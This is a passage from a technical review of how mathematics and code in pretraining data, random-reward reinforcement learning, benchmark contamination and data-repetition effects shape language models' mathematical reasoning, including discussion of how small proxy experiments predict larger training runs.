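Random rewards produced almost three-quarters of the gain that correct rewards did. Random rewards carry no information about mathematics, so the model must already have had the ability that training brought out. Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models trained the same way mostly stayed the same or got worse with random and wrong rewards. The OLMo 2 models improved substantially only when the reward depended on the correct answer.

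These results weaken the case for transfer from puzzles. Training on logic had raised another Qwen model's MATH500 score by 24 points, about the same gain as random rewards produced here. The comparison is loose because the models differ, but it shows that a large gain in mathematics need not come from anything in the training problems. A puzzle experiment could include a random-reward run as a control, as the conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends for reinforcement learning in general.

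Random rewards can change a model systematically because of the clipping rule in GRPO. They push a token's probability up as often as down, so without clipping the changes would cancel out on average. The rule stops reinforcing a change once the probability has moved by more than a set proportion, such as 20%. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares two tokens. One with a probability of 0.5 has limits of 0.4 and 0.6, which small updates rarely reach. One at 0.85 has limits of 0.68 and 1.02. No probability can exceed 1, so the rule limits how far the second token's probability can fall but not how far it can rise, and the token tends to become more probable. Training therefore strengthens the model's existing tendencies. When Shao and colleagues turned clipping off, the consistent gain disappeared, and scores in individual runs rose or fell by chance.

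Qwen2.5-Math-7B often wrote Python to solve math problems. Asked for the distance between (2, −6) and (−4, 3), it wrote a short program, wrote the output 10.816653826391969 without being able to run the code, and answered 3√13. It used code in 65% of its MATH500 answers before training and in over 90% after training with random rewards. Answers with code were right 61% of the time, compared with 28% for answers without it.

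The models might have used code more often on easier problems, so Shao and colleagues also forced several models to begin their answers with "Let's solve this using Python." Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy rose from 49.4% to 64.4%, while Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's fell from 36.8% to 15.2%. They conjecture that Qwen2.5-Math saw many solutions that use code in pretraining. If so, it learned a useful method from text that mixes code with mathematics, which fits the evidence that such text helps more than pure code. But Alibaba has not published the data, and the general Qwen2.5-7B fell from 41.6% to 22.2% when forced to begin the same way.

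Part of the gain may only reflect a low starting score. Qwen2.5-Math-7B is so sensitive to its prompt that even meaningless placeholder text can raise its accuracy. Wu and colleagues found that the official chat format considerably lowered the model's score before reinforcement learning, and that much of the apparent gain only restored the score it had without the format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that reinforcement learning should at least beat the gain from putting a few worked examples in the prompt, which requires no further training.

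### Contaminated benchmarks

A model may also have seen the test problems in its training data, which researchers call contamination. Benchmark problems and their solutions are on public websites, so a developer who collects web text on a large scale is likely to collect some of them. Wu and colleagues tested for contamination by showing models only the beginning of each problem. One problem is to find how many positive integers n > 1 make 2²⁴ a perfect nth power. Given only "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B completed the original question word for word and then gave the correct answer, 7, while Llama 3.1 8B produced a different question.

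The table shows the share of problems that each model completed word for word when given the first 60% of the text. The LiveMathBench version used here was released in May 2025, after the Qwen2.5 models.

| Model | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveMathBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 54.6 | 20.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.2 | 13.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

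Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the correct answer to 53.6% of the truncated MATH500 problems, compared with 2.0% on LiveMathBench, so it had almost certainly seen the MATH500 problems before. Qwen3 models showed similar signs of memorisation. Most of the puzzle experiments started from Qwen2.5 or Qwen3 models and measured transfer on MATH500 or on AIME papers from 2024 and earlier, so some of the apparent improvement in mathematics may have been recall of published problems.

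To find out whether random rewards work without memorised answers, Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic expressions, each with 5 or 10 steps. Many of the answers are long decimals, so the reward gave partial credit for coming close:

reward = 1 − ½ min(|a − b|, 1) − ½ min(|a − b| / |b|, 1),

where a is the model's answer and b the correct one. (A tiny constant added to |b| prevents division by zero.) An answer of 10.5 instead of 10 earns 1 − 0.25 − 0.025, or 0.725. With these rewards Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily and eventually beat the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. With random rewards, training was unstable and brought no reliable gain. With reversed rewards, performance collapsed.

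They conclude that contamination, rather than Qwen's strength in mathematics, explains the gains from random rewards. The AIME results in *Spurious Rewards* support this conclusion. Random rewards and rewards for wrong answers each raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on the 2024 exams by 10.2 points. On the 2025 exams, whose problems were too recent to be in the model's training data, rewards other than those for correct answers changed its score by only −0.4 to 4.5 points.

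However, besides using new problems, the arithmetic test replaces MATH500's varied questions with long decimal calculations, on which a habit such as writing Python may be of little use to a model that can't run the program. Shao and colleagues also found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B kept its accuracy when they changed the numbers in familiar problems, which it could not have done by recalling answers. Recall and amplified habits probably both contributed. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) traces the effect to particular layers of the model, but it doesn't show how much each contributed, because it treats questions the model got wrong before training and right afterwards as leaked, which largely assumes that recall explains the improvement.

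Either way, the source is pretraining. Shao and colleagues write in the abstract of their revised paper that the gains from random rewards "do not reflect genuine capability improvements".

### Giving Llama more mathematics

Qwen and Llama differ in many ways besides their training data, so Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) changed the training of Llama itself in *OctoThinker*. They first gave Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5-3B identical reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. Qwen improved on every test, and its answers grew steadily longer. Llama gained little, and on GSM8K it got worse. It tended to give an answer at once and then repeat itself until it reached the limit of 4,096 tokens.

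They then mid-trained copies of Llama on 20 billion tokens from different collections of mathematical web pages before applying the same reinforcement learning. The copies trained on MegaMath-Web-Pro, which a language model had cleaned up, improved substantially. A copy trained on FineMath-4plus improved only marginally and still repeated itself. Both collections are mathematics, so the amount of mathematics alone does not determine how a model responds to reinforcement learning.

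More mid-training also helped. Copies of the model mid-trained on 70 billion and 100 billion tokens scored about the same before reinforcement learning, but the 100-billion-token copy did better afterward. Testing only the base model can therefore miss some of the benefit of mid-training.

In the full version, Llama trained for 200 billion tokens, of which 72.5% were refined mathematical web pages, and then for 20 billion more. The second stage came in several versions, one of which included long solutions with self-checking. These are the scores before reinforcement learning:

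| Llama 3.2 3B | GSM8K | MATH500 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 30.5 | 7.4 | 2.1 |
| After 200 billion tokens | 56.0 | 22.4 | 3.4 |
| After 20 billion more, with long solutions | 56.1 | 25.8 | 4.7 |

After reinforcement learning, the version with long solutions performed about as well as Qwen2.5-3B. This is the best evidence that Llama's weak response came from its earlier training, because the model and the reinforcement learning stayed the same.

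The result is weaker evidence that Llama specifically lacked mathematics data. Wang and colleagues did not train another copy on 220 billion tokens of general text for comparison, and 12.5% of the first stage was code or text interleaved with code. Llama's original problem was also partly how it presented its answers. Adding 1% of ordinary instruction data to the mid-training made answer lengths more stable in one set of runs, and a more explicit prompt did the same in another. Mid-training may have taught Llama how to set out a solution as well as the mathematics in it.

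### Learning beyond pretraining

If pretraining determines so much, reinforcement learning might only elicit abilities a model already has. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025) tested this with computer-generated word problems about related quantities, such as the numbers of animals in several zoos. The program exactly controlled each problem's difficulty, measured as the number of arithmetic operations. An answer counted as correct only if every intermediate step was also correct.

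One study pretrained models with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of problems with 2 to 10 operations, then applied GRPO to problems from one of four ranges of difficulty. On problems with 2 to 10 operations, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but never pass@128. The models could already solve these problems and learned to solve them more consistently.

By contrast, training on harder problems, with 11 to 14 operations, which the pretrained model solved only occasionally, raised pass@128 both in that range and on problems with 15 to 20 operations, where it had been close to zero. The largest gain was 42 points. The model had learned to combine familiar steps into longer chains than any in its pretraining data, so reinforcement learning did more than elicit existing ability. Training on problems that were too easy or too hard did not produce such consistent gains. Zhang and colleagues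 think this explains why researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning adds new ability: those who find none have mostly tested familiar mathematics and programming, while those who find some have used tasks that pretraining barely covered.

They next varied how much of the pretraining data came from a second setting. In pretraining, the models learned to solve problems of every length in the first setting, but saw the second only in two-operation examples, if at all. Reinforcement learning then used both settings equally. When the two-operation examples had made up none or 0.1% of the pretraining data, the model did not learn to solve problems in the second setting. With 1%, it learned to solve even those with 20 operations.

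The 1% threshold may not apply elsewhere. These models were trained only on arithmetic problems, and the two settings used the same arithmetic, so transfer between them is much easier than transfer from logic puzzles to algebra. Still, the result suggests why small amounts of mathematics in a general corpus could matter so much to later training.

The problems with 11 to 14 operations could be used for mid-training instead of reinforcement learning. With total computation held roughly constant, using most of it for mid-training and then a little for reinforcement learning gave the best pass@1 in that range. On problems with 15 to 20 operations, using most of it for reinforcement learning worked better, though some mid-training still helped.

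Real competition problems seem to follow part of this pattern. *Learning to Solve Hard Problems in RL for LLMs* (Noukhovitch, 2026) sorted the 30 problems of the 2025 AIME by how often the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model solved them, then tracked each group through reinforcement learning on mathematics. Most of the improvement came from the easiest group, which the base model had solved 22.7% of the time. Problems it had never solved in 32 attempts mostly stayed unsolved. An average score can therefore rise a lot while the set of problems the model can solve hardly changes.

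### School problems with GPT-2

GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, was pretrained on far less mathematics than newer models. In June 2026 Hugh Zhang reported that its largest version, with 1.5 billion parameters, had reached 24% on GSM8K after reinforcement learning and training on worked solutions from a newer model. DeepSeek's 1.3-billion-parameter model scored 20.5% after training on 150 billion tokens of mathematical web pages, though without fine-tuning for the test. A model evidently does not need a modern, mathematics-heavy pretraining corpus to solve a fair number of school problems.

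But GPT-2 still relied on mathematics data. The worked solutions are very concentrated mathematics data, written by a model with its own mathematical training. GPT-2 learned from them which operations to choose and how to set them out, so it got much of its mathematics from fine-tuning instead of pretraining. The 24% also reflects the combined effects of the solutions and the reinforcement learning.

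Reinforcement learning does not always need worked solutions. *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026) applies it directly to checkpoints, copies of a model saved partway through pretraining. On GSM8K, this could match fine-tuning on worked solutions, although the model learned only from its own attempts and their rewards. The checkpoint must therefore have already learned some arithmetic. Giving GPT-2 the same reinforcement learning without the worked solutions would show whether it had learned enough from general web text to start learning from rewards.

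## How data volume and model size confound the comparisons

Researchers usually vary the share of one kind of text in a training mixture and attribute any change in scores to that text. But changing the share also changes how many tokens of that text the model trains on, how often its documents repeat, and either the amount of other text or the total length of training. These effects depend on the training budget and model size, so a result from a small experiment may not hold in a large one.

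### What else changes with a share

Suppose a developer has 10 billion distinct tokens of mathematics and an unlimited supply of other text. If D is the total number of training tokens, h the share of mathematics and U the number of distinct mathematical tokens, the number of passes over the mathematics is

r = h × D / U.

| Total training tokens | Share of mathematics | Mathematical tokens read | Passes | Other text |
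|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 billion | 10% | 10 billion | 1 | 90 billion |
| 100 billion | 20% | 20 billion | 2 | 80 billion |
| 1 trillion | 10% | 100 billion | 10 | 900 billion |
| 1 trillion | 20% | 200 billion | 20 | 800 billion |

If a developer has 10 billion tokens of mathematics, a 10% share means one pass over them in a 100-billion-token run and ten passes in a 1-trillion-token run. Keeping the longer run to one pass would require cutting the share to 1%. Raising the share from 10% to 20% also displaces 10 billion tokens of other text in the shorter run and 100 billion in the longer one. Adding mathematics without removing other text avoids this loss but requires more computation. In the shorter run, keeping all 90 billion tokens of other text at a 20% mathematics share would mean training on 112.5 billion tokens.

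Repeated text teaches a model less each time. Muennighoff and colleagues studied this in 2023 by training on several passes over a single corpus. According to the summary by Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, about four passes are nearly as good as new text, meaningful gains continue to about 16, and they end at about 40. Sedova and colleagues use a formula that converts r passes into an equivalent amount of new text:

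effective tokens = U × (1 + R × (1 − e^(−(r − 1)/R))).

R is a constant fitted to the results. The first few passes count almost in full, but no number of passes is worth more than U × (1 + R) new tokens. With R = 10, chosen only for illustration, doubling the share of mathematics in the shorter run nearly doubles its effective amount, from 10 billion tokens to 19.5 billion. In the longer run, the same change raises it by only 37%, from 69 billion to 95 billion, and displaces ten times as much other text. A developer who found that a 20% share worked better than 10% in the shorter run could not assume the same for the longer one.

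Sedova and colleagues tested data repetition in more than 2,000 training runs, with models of 101 to 805 million parameters. Each run mixed a small target corpus with plentiful general text. The targets included German, French and Swahili web pages, and OpenWebMath samples of 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion tokens. The best number of passes over the target reached 15 to 20, far above the usual guideline of four, probably because the general text kept adding new material.

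One of the paper's results shows that the share of German in the training data can be misleading by itself. With 50 million tokens of German, the best share was 9.5% for the model with 101 million parameters and 1.9% for the one with 539 million. The lower share does not show that the larger model needs much less German, because both models passed over the German text about 20 times. Each trained on about 100 tokens per parameter, so the larger one trained for more than five times as long.

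Larger models also overfitted sooner at the same share of target text, meaning that their loss on unseen text from the target source began to rise earlier in training. Before that point, they still reached a lower loss than smaller models. Both effects were especially strong in mathematics. A share of mathematics that suits a small model may therefore be too high for a larger one trained on the same corpus for the same length of time. These experiments measured loss on the target text and did not test whether the models could solve problems.

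Repetition also affects how useful code appears to be. A developer who runs short of mathematics data can repeat it or fill the rest of the training budget with something else, such as code. The code is then compared with an eleventh pass over the same mathematics instead of a first pass over new mathematics, so adding it may give better results even if it teaches no mathematical reasoning. Microsoft AI's developers suspected a similar effect when extra science data helped more than code in small models but less in a large one.

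### Why mathematics may have no single share of the credit

Even with perfect control over repetition and volume, the question of what fraction of a model's ability comes from mathematics may have no single answer. Suppose that four models, identical except for their data, score as follows on a test:

| | Without mathematics | With mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Without code | 5 | 40 |
| With code | 10 | 55 |

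The score is 5 points with neither mathematics nor code in the corpus, 10 with code alone, 40 with mathematics alone, and 55 with both. Mathematics therefore adds 35 points without code and 45 with it, while code adds 5 points without mathematics and 15 with it. The two kinds of data interact, because 10 of the points appear only when both are present.

The model with both ingredients scores 50 points more than the model with neither. Adding each ingredient separately to the corpus that has neither raises the score by 35 and 5 points, a total of 40. Removing each separately from the full corpus lowers the score by 45 and 15 points, a total of 60. Both experiments are sound, but neither shows how much each ingredient contributes to the 50-point difference.

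The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing what a group earns together, averages each ingredient's contribution over every order in which the ingredients could be added. Mathematics contributes 35 points if added first and 45 if added second, so its value is 40. Code contributes 5 if added first and 15 if added second, so its value is 10. The two values add up to 50, which gives mathematics 80% of the gain. But the rule's equal split of the interaction is a convention, not a fact about the models. For a developer who already has mathematics data and is considering adding code, the relevant figure is the 15 points code contributes when added second, not its Shapley value of 10.

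DeepSeek's continued-training runs can fill a table of this kind, although the two models without code trained on general text instead. On GSM8K without tools, mathematics added 16.2 points after general text and 16.0 after code, giving Shapley values of 16.1 points for mathematics and 2.9 for code. When the same models could use Python, mathematics added 11.0 points after general text but only 5.0 after code, and the values are 8.0 and 6.1. Mathematics' share of the combined gain is therefore 85% without tools and 57% with Python, partly because the code-trained model lost programming skill during its mathematics stage. The runs with mathematics were also longer, so the values for mathematics include any benefit of extra training.

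Shapley values also depend on how researchers define the kinds of data. Moving notebooks from "code" to "mathematics" would change both values without changing any model. Computing the values for n kinds of data takes 2ⁿ models, one for each combination. The corpus from which Zhao and colleagues removed mathematics and code has seven domains, so a full set of values would take 128 models, but they trained three for each architecture.

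### Varying the mathematics data

Different kinds of mathematics data also have different effects. In *Understanding the Role of Reasoning Data in Pretraining*, small models had the lowest loss on GSM8K when worked solutions made up 20% of the data and mathematical web pages the rest. But the solutions totalled only 277 million tokens and the models trained on 10 billion, so increasing the share of solutions also meant repeating them more.

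| Share of worked solutions | Passes over the solutions | Loss on GSM8K solutions |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1.785 |
| 10% | 3.6 | 1.613 |
| 20% | 7.2 | 1.608 |
| 30% | 10.8 | 1.674 |
| 50% | 18 | 1.768 |
| 70% | 25 | 2.035 |
| 100% | 36 | 7.513 |

The model trained only on solutions largely memorised them. Its training loss fell to 0.2 while its loss on GSM8K kept rising. The best share, 20%, therefore applies to a small collection in a run of this length. With ten times as many distinct solutions, a model could train on a larger share with less repetition, and the best share might be higher.

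A second experiment tested whether it helps to hold the solutions back until later in training. Solutions made up 20% of all tokens in every run, so the amount of repetition was the same, but the delayed runs began with web pages alone and then switched to a mixture with a higher share of solutions. Loss on GSM8K was 1.744 when the solutions were present from the start, 1.771 when they were added after 40% of training, and 2.411 when they were added after 80%. Delaying the solutions did not help, though short delays did little harm. The worst result may be due to concentration as much as timing, because that model saw only solutions for the last fifth of its training.

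Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025) studied timing at a much larger scale in *Front-Loading Reasoning*. They trained four models with 8 billion parameters from scratch, each on 1 trillion tokens. The baseline used only a general corpus, which already contained mathematics and code. For the other three, questions with reasoned answers replaced 20% of the corpus. One model had a small, carefully selected set, another had a large and varied set, and the third had both. They then fine-tuned all four models on the same high-quality solutions. The table gives average mathematics scores. The second average includes two AIME exams as well as GSM8K and MATH500, so the two columns are not comparable.

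| Reasoning data in pretraining | After pretraining | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.2 | 42.8 |
| None, with twice the fine-tuning data | – | 48.1 |
| Small set | 52.6 | 50.5 |
| Large set | 75.6 | 60.8 |
| Both sets | 72.4 | 64.7 |

Even with twice the fine-tuning data, the baseline scored below the weakest of the other models. The gap remained after reinforcement learning, when the model pretrained on both sets scored 45.2% on the 2024 AIME and the baseline scored 12.3%. Akter and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning cannot fully replace pretraining on reasoning data.

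The results support this for the amounts tested. But the other models were pretrained on about 200 billion tokens of reasoning data and then had the same fine-tuning as the baseline, so they received more reasoning data in total as well as receiving it earlier. A fair test of timing would give every model the same total. Doubling the baseline's fine-tuning also brought it within 2.5 points of the model with the small set, and a further increase might have closed that gap.

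Repetition may explain part of the difference between the small and large sets, which Akter and colleagues attribute to scale and diversity. The large set has 336 billion tokens, so the model didn't finish one pass over it. The model must have read the small set's 1.2 million examples many times, because they would have to average about 167,000 tokens each to fill 200 billion tokens without repetition. The gains also can't be attributed to mathematics alone, because only 56% of the large set is mathematics and the rest is code, science and general reasoning.

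The way a text is written can matter even when its subject and its share of the training data stay the same. Fujii, Tajima and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting Pre-Training Data Boosts LLM Performance in Math and Code*, continued the pretraining of Llama 3.1 8B for 50 billion tokens, of which 4.79% was mathematics. One run used FineMath-4+, a collection of mathematical web pages. The other used SwallowMath, a version of the same collection rewritten by a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The model removed page headers, dates and privacy notices, restored missing context, and set out solutions step by step.

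The run trained on SwallowMath gained 12.4 points more than the other run on GSM8K and 7.6 points more on MATH. Both differences are at least six standard errors and larger than most effects researchers have attributed to code. The two runs had the same share of mathematics in their training data, so that share can't explain the differences.

Fujii and colleagues describe the gain as an improvement in quality, but the quantity of mathematics may also have changed. A page without its headers and notices uses fewer tokens, so the same token budget probably covers more mathematics. The rewriting model also added steps drawn from its own mathematical training. Fujii and colleagues checked whether its output contained memorized benchmark problems. They found no close matches with GSM8K or MATH, and the score on GSM-Plus, a benchmark newer than the rewriting model's training data, rose from 35.8%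 to 46.5%. But GSM-Plus consists of altered GSM8K problems, so it is not a fully independent check.

### Predicting large runs from small ones

Training many full-size models on different mixtures takes too much computation, so developers test mixtures on small proxy models. DoReMi (2023) trains a proxy model while giving more weight to domains where it lags behind a reference model, then uses the resulting weights for the large run. RegMix trains many small models on different mixtures and fits a regression that predicts loss from each domain's share of the data. *Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws* (2026) sets its computation target at 2% of that needed for the full run. Data mixing laws are formulas that predict the loss in each domain from the domains' shares. Researchers fit them to small runs and use them to find the best mixture.

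*Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws* cites a 2025 comparison by Chen and colleagues in which none of these methods consistently beat sampling every domain equally. Chen and colleagues blamed formulas that leave out interactions between domains. For example, with the invented scores for code and mathematics, a formula that adds the separate gains to the baseline predicts 45 for the model with both, but the true score is 55.

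Researchers also disagree about whether the best data mixture depends on scale. Shukor and colleagues proposed an additive law in which the best shares are the same at every size. *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (2026) proposes a law in which the best shares change with scale. This second law, fitted only to small runs, was used to predict a mixture for a model with 700 million parameters and 16 billion training tokens. The predicted mixture beat both the additive law's mixture and the one that was best for a model with 200 million parameters and 8 billion tokens. The comparison changed model size and training length together, so either could be responsible for the shift.

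Repetition can cause much of the error when developers use small tests to choose a data mixture for a larger run. Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026), in *Repetition Mismatch*, mixed general web pages with WikiText, a 117-million-token set of good Wikipedia articles, and judged each mixture by its loss on unseen WikiText. For a model with 1.17 billion parameters trained on 3.7 billion tokens, the best mixture was 15% WikiText, or about five passes through the set. In a run one-sixteenth as long, the best mixture was 100% WikiText, because even that share meant only about two passes.

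Zhou and colleagues corrected this by shrinking WikiText as well. If a test run is one-sixteenth as long and uses one-sixteenth of the articles, the model passes over them as many times at each share as it would in the full run. The predicted best share was then within 10 percentage points of the actual one. In the example with 10 billion tokens of mathematics, a 100-billion-token test of the trillion-token run should therefore use only 1 billion of the mathematics tokens.

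The correction failed for a model with 30 million parameters. Its full run needed about 24 passes over WikiText, and after the cut it had too little distinct text to learn from. Several uncorrected tests of increasing length also predicted the best share well, and for the largest model they eventually did better than the corrected tests, but four such tests used 94% as many tokens as the full run. All these results concern loss on encyclopaedic or medical text, so they may not apply to solving mathematics problems.

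Training settings can also reverse a ranking of datasets. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared two versions of a web corpus, one with stricter removal of duplicates. A 125-million-parameter model did better when trained on the original at one learning rate, but on the stricter version at a slightly higher rate.

They explain such reversals with an approximation for a single training step. If η is the learning rate, the step changes the loss on the test text by about

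−η × a + ½ × η² × c,

where a measures how well the training text's gradient agrees with that of the test text, and c how sharply the test loss curves along the step. Suppose one corpus has a = 1 and c = 40, and another has a = 0.8 and c = 10. At η = 0.001, the first lowers the loss by 0.00098 and the second by 0.00080. At η = 0.02, the first lowers it by 0.012 and the second by 0.014, so the second is now better.

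Wang and colleagues recommend training proxy models at a very low learning rate, where the first term dominates. They ranked 23 corpora with the 125-million-parameter model, using loss on a broad collection of text rather than on mathematics, and compared the ranking with that of a 1-billion-parameter model whose settings they had tuned for each corpus. When the small model was trained at a common learning rate, many corpora ranked differently in the two models. At a very low rate, the correlation between the two rankings was above 0.95. Still, code and prose may well suit different learning rates, and an experiment that trains every mixture with the same settings could favour one of them for that reason alone.

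### Noise, low scores and cost

In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) made the most extensive check of whether small experiments predict the results of larger ones. They trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on 25 corpora, including one version of a corpus with code removed and another with both mathematics and code removed. For each pair of corpora, they checked whether the one that gave the better small model also gave the better large one. Rankings at 150 million parameters predicted this correctly for about 80% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. None of the eight methods they tested that extrapolated from several sizes was more accurate than ranking at a single size for the same amount of computation.

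The 80% figure is an average over ten multiple-choice tests of knowledge and common sense. Mathematics was much harder to predict. On GSM8K and another mathematics benchmark, small models' scores were little better than chance at predicting which corpus would produce the higher score at 1 billion parameters. Replacing those scores with the probability the small models gave the correct answer made two programming tests predictable but did not help with mathematics. Predictions for mathematics became more than 80% accurate only when Magnusson and colleagues also judged the large models by the probability they gave the correct answer.

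The 1-billion-parameter models probably solved too few mathematics problems for their scores to rank them reliably. If two models solve 2% and 3% of GSM8K, they differ by about 13 problems, and chance could easily reverse their order. Small experiments that report only loss on mathematical text, such as the sweep of worked solutions, avoid this difficulty but do not show which data helps a model solve the most problems.

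Magnusson and colleagues also measured how much scores vary between runs that differ only in their random start and data order. At 1 billion parameters, the standard deviation was up to 2 percentage points. If it is 2 points for each run, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 2 × √2, or 2.8 points. That difference would have to exceed about 5.5 points to stand out clearly from chance, even with an unlimited number of test problems. DeepSeek's 2.8-point advantage for code on GSM8K would fall well short. The variation on GSM8K may be larger or smaller than on the multiple-choice tests, but it can't be estimated from most of the mathematics studies because they trained each model only once.

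More runs would reduce the uncertainty, but slowly. With n runs for each mixture, the standard error of the difference is 2 × √(2/n) points, so measuring the difference to within 2 points at 95% confidence takes eight runs of each. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, at $2.75 million a run, those 16 runs would cost $44 million. The *DataDecide* experiments took about 820,000 hours on Nvidia's H100 processors, although no model exceeded 1 billion parameters.

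### Comparing released models

Researchers could avoid the cost of training by using models that developers have already released. They would collect each model's mathematics score, size, training length and data mixture, then fit a regression such as

score = a + b × log N + c × log D + d × m + e × k,

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, m the share of mathematics and k the share of code. The coefficient d would estimate the effect of mathematics with size, training length and code held constant. This approach can include models far larger than any in the controlled experiments.

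The regression's main weakness is that released models differ in many ways at once, which is partly why Magnusson and colleagues trained their own. Developers who use more mathematics may also filter their web pages more carefully, write more synthetic problems and do more fine-tuning. If the regression leaves these differences out, d includes part of their effect. The shares of the training data also add up to 100%, so d depends on what text the mathematics replaces.

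There are fewer useful data points than models. The 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3 share a training recipe, so they are better evidence about the effect of size than about the effect of data. Models with undisclosed data mixtures cannot be included. Contamination also biases the comparison, because a model such as Qwen2.5-Math, which can complete many MATH500 problems from memory, would make a large share of mathematics in the training data look more useful than it is.

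Comparisons of released models are more useful for suggesting experiments. The contrast between Qwen and Llama, for example, led to the OctoThinker runs.
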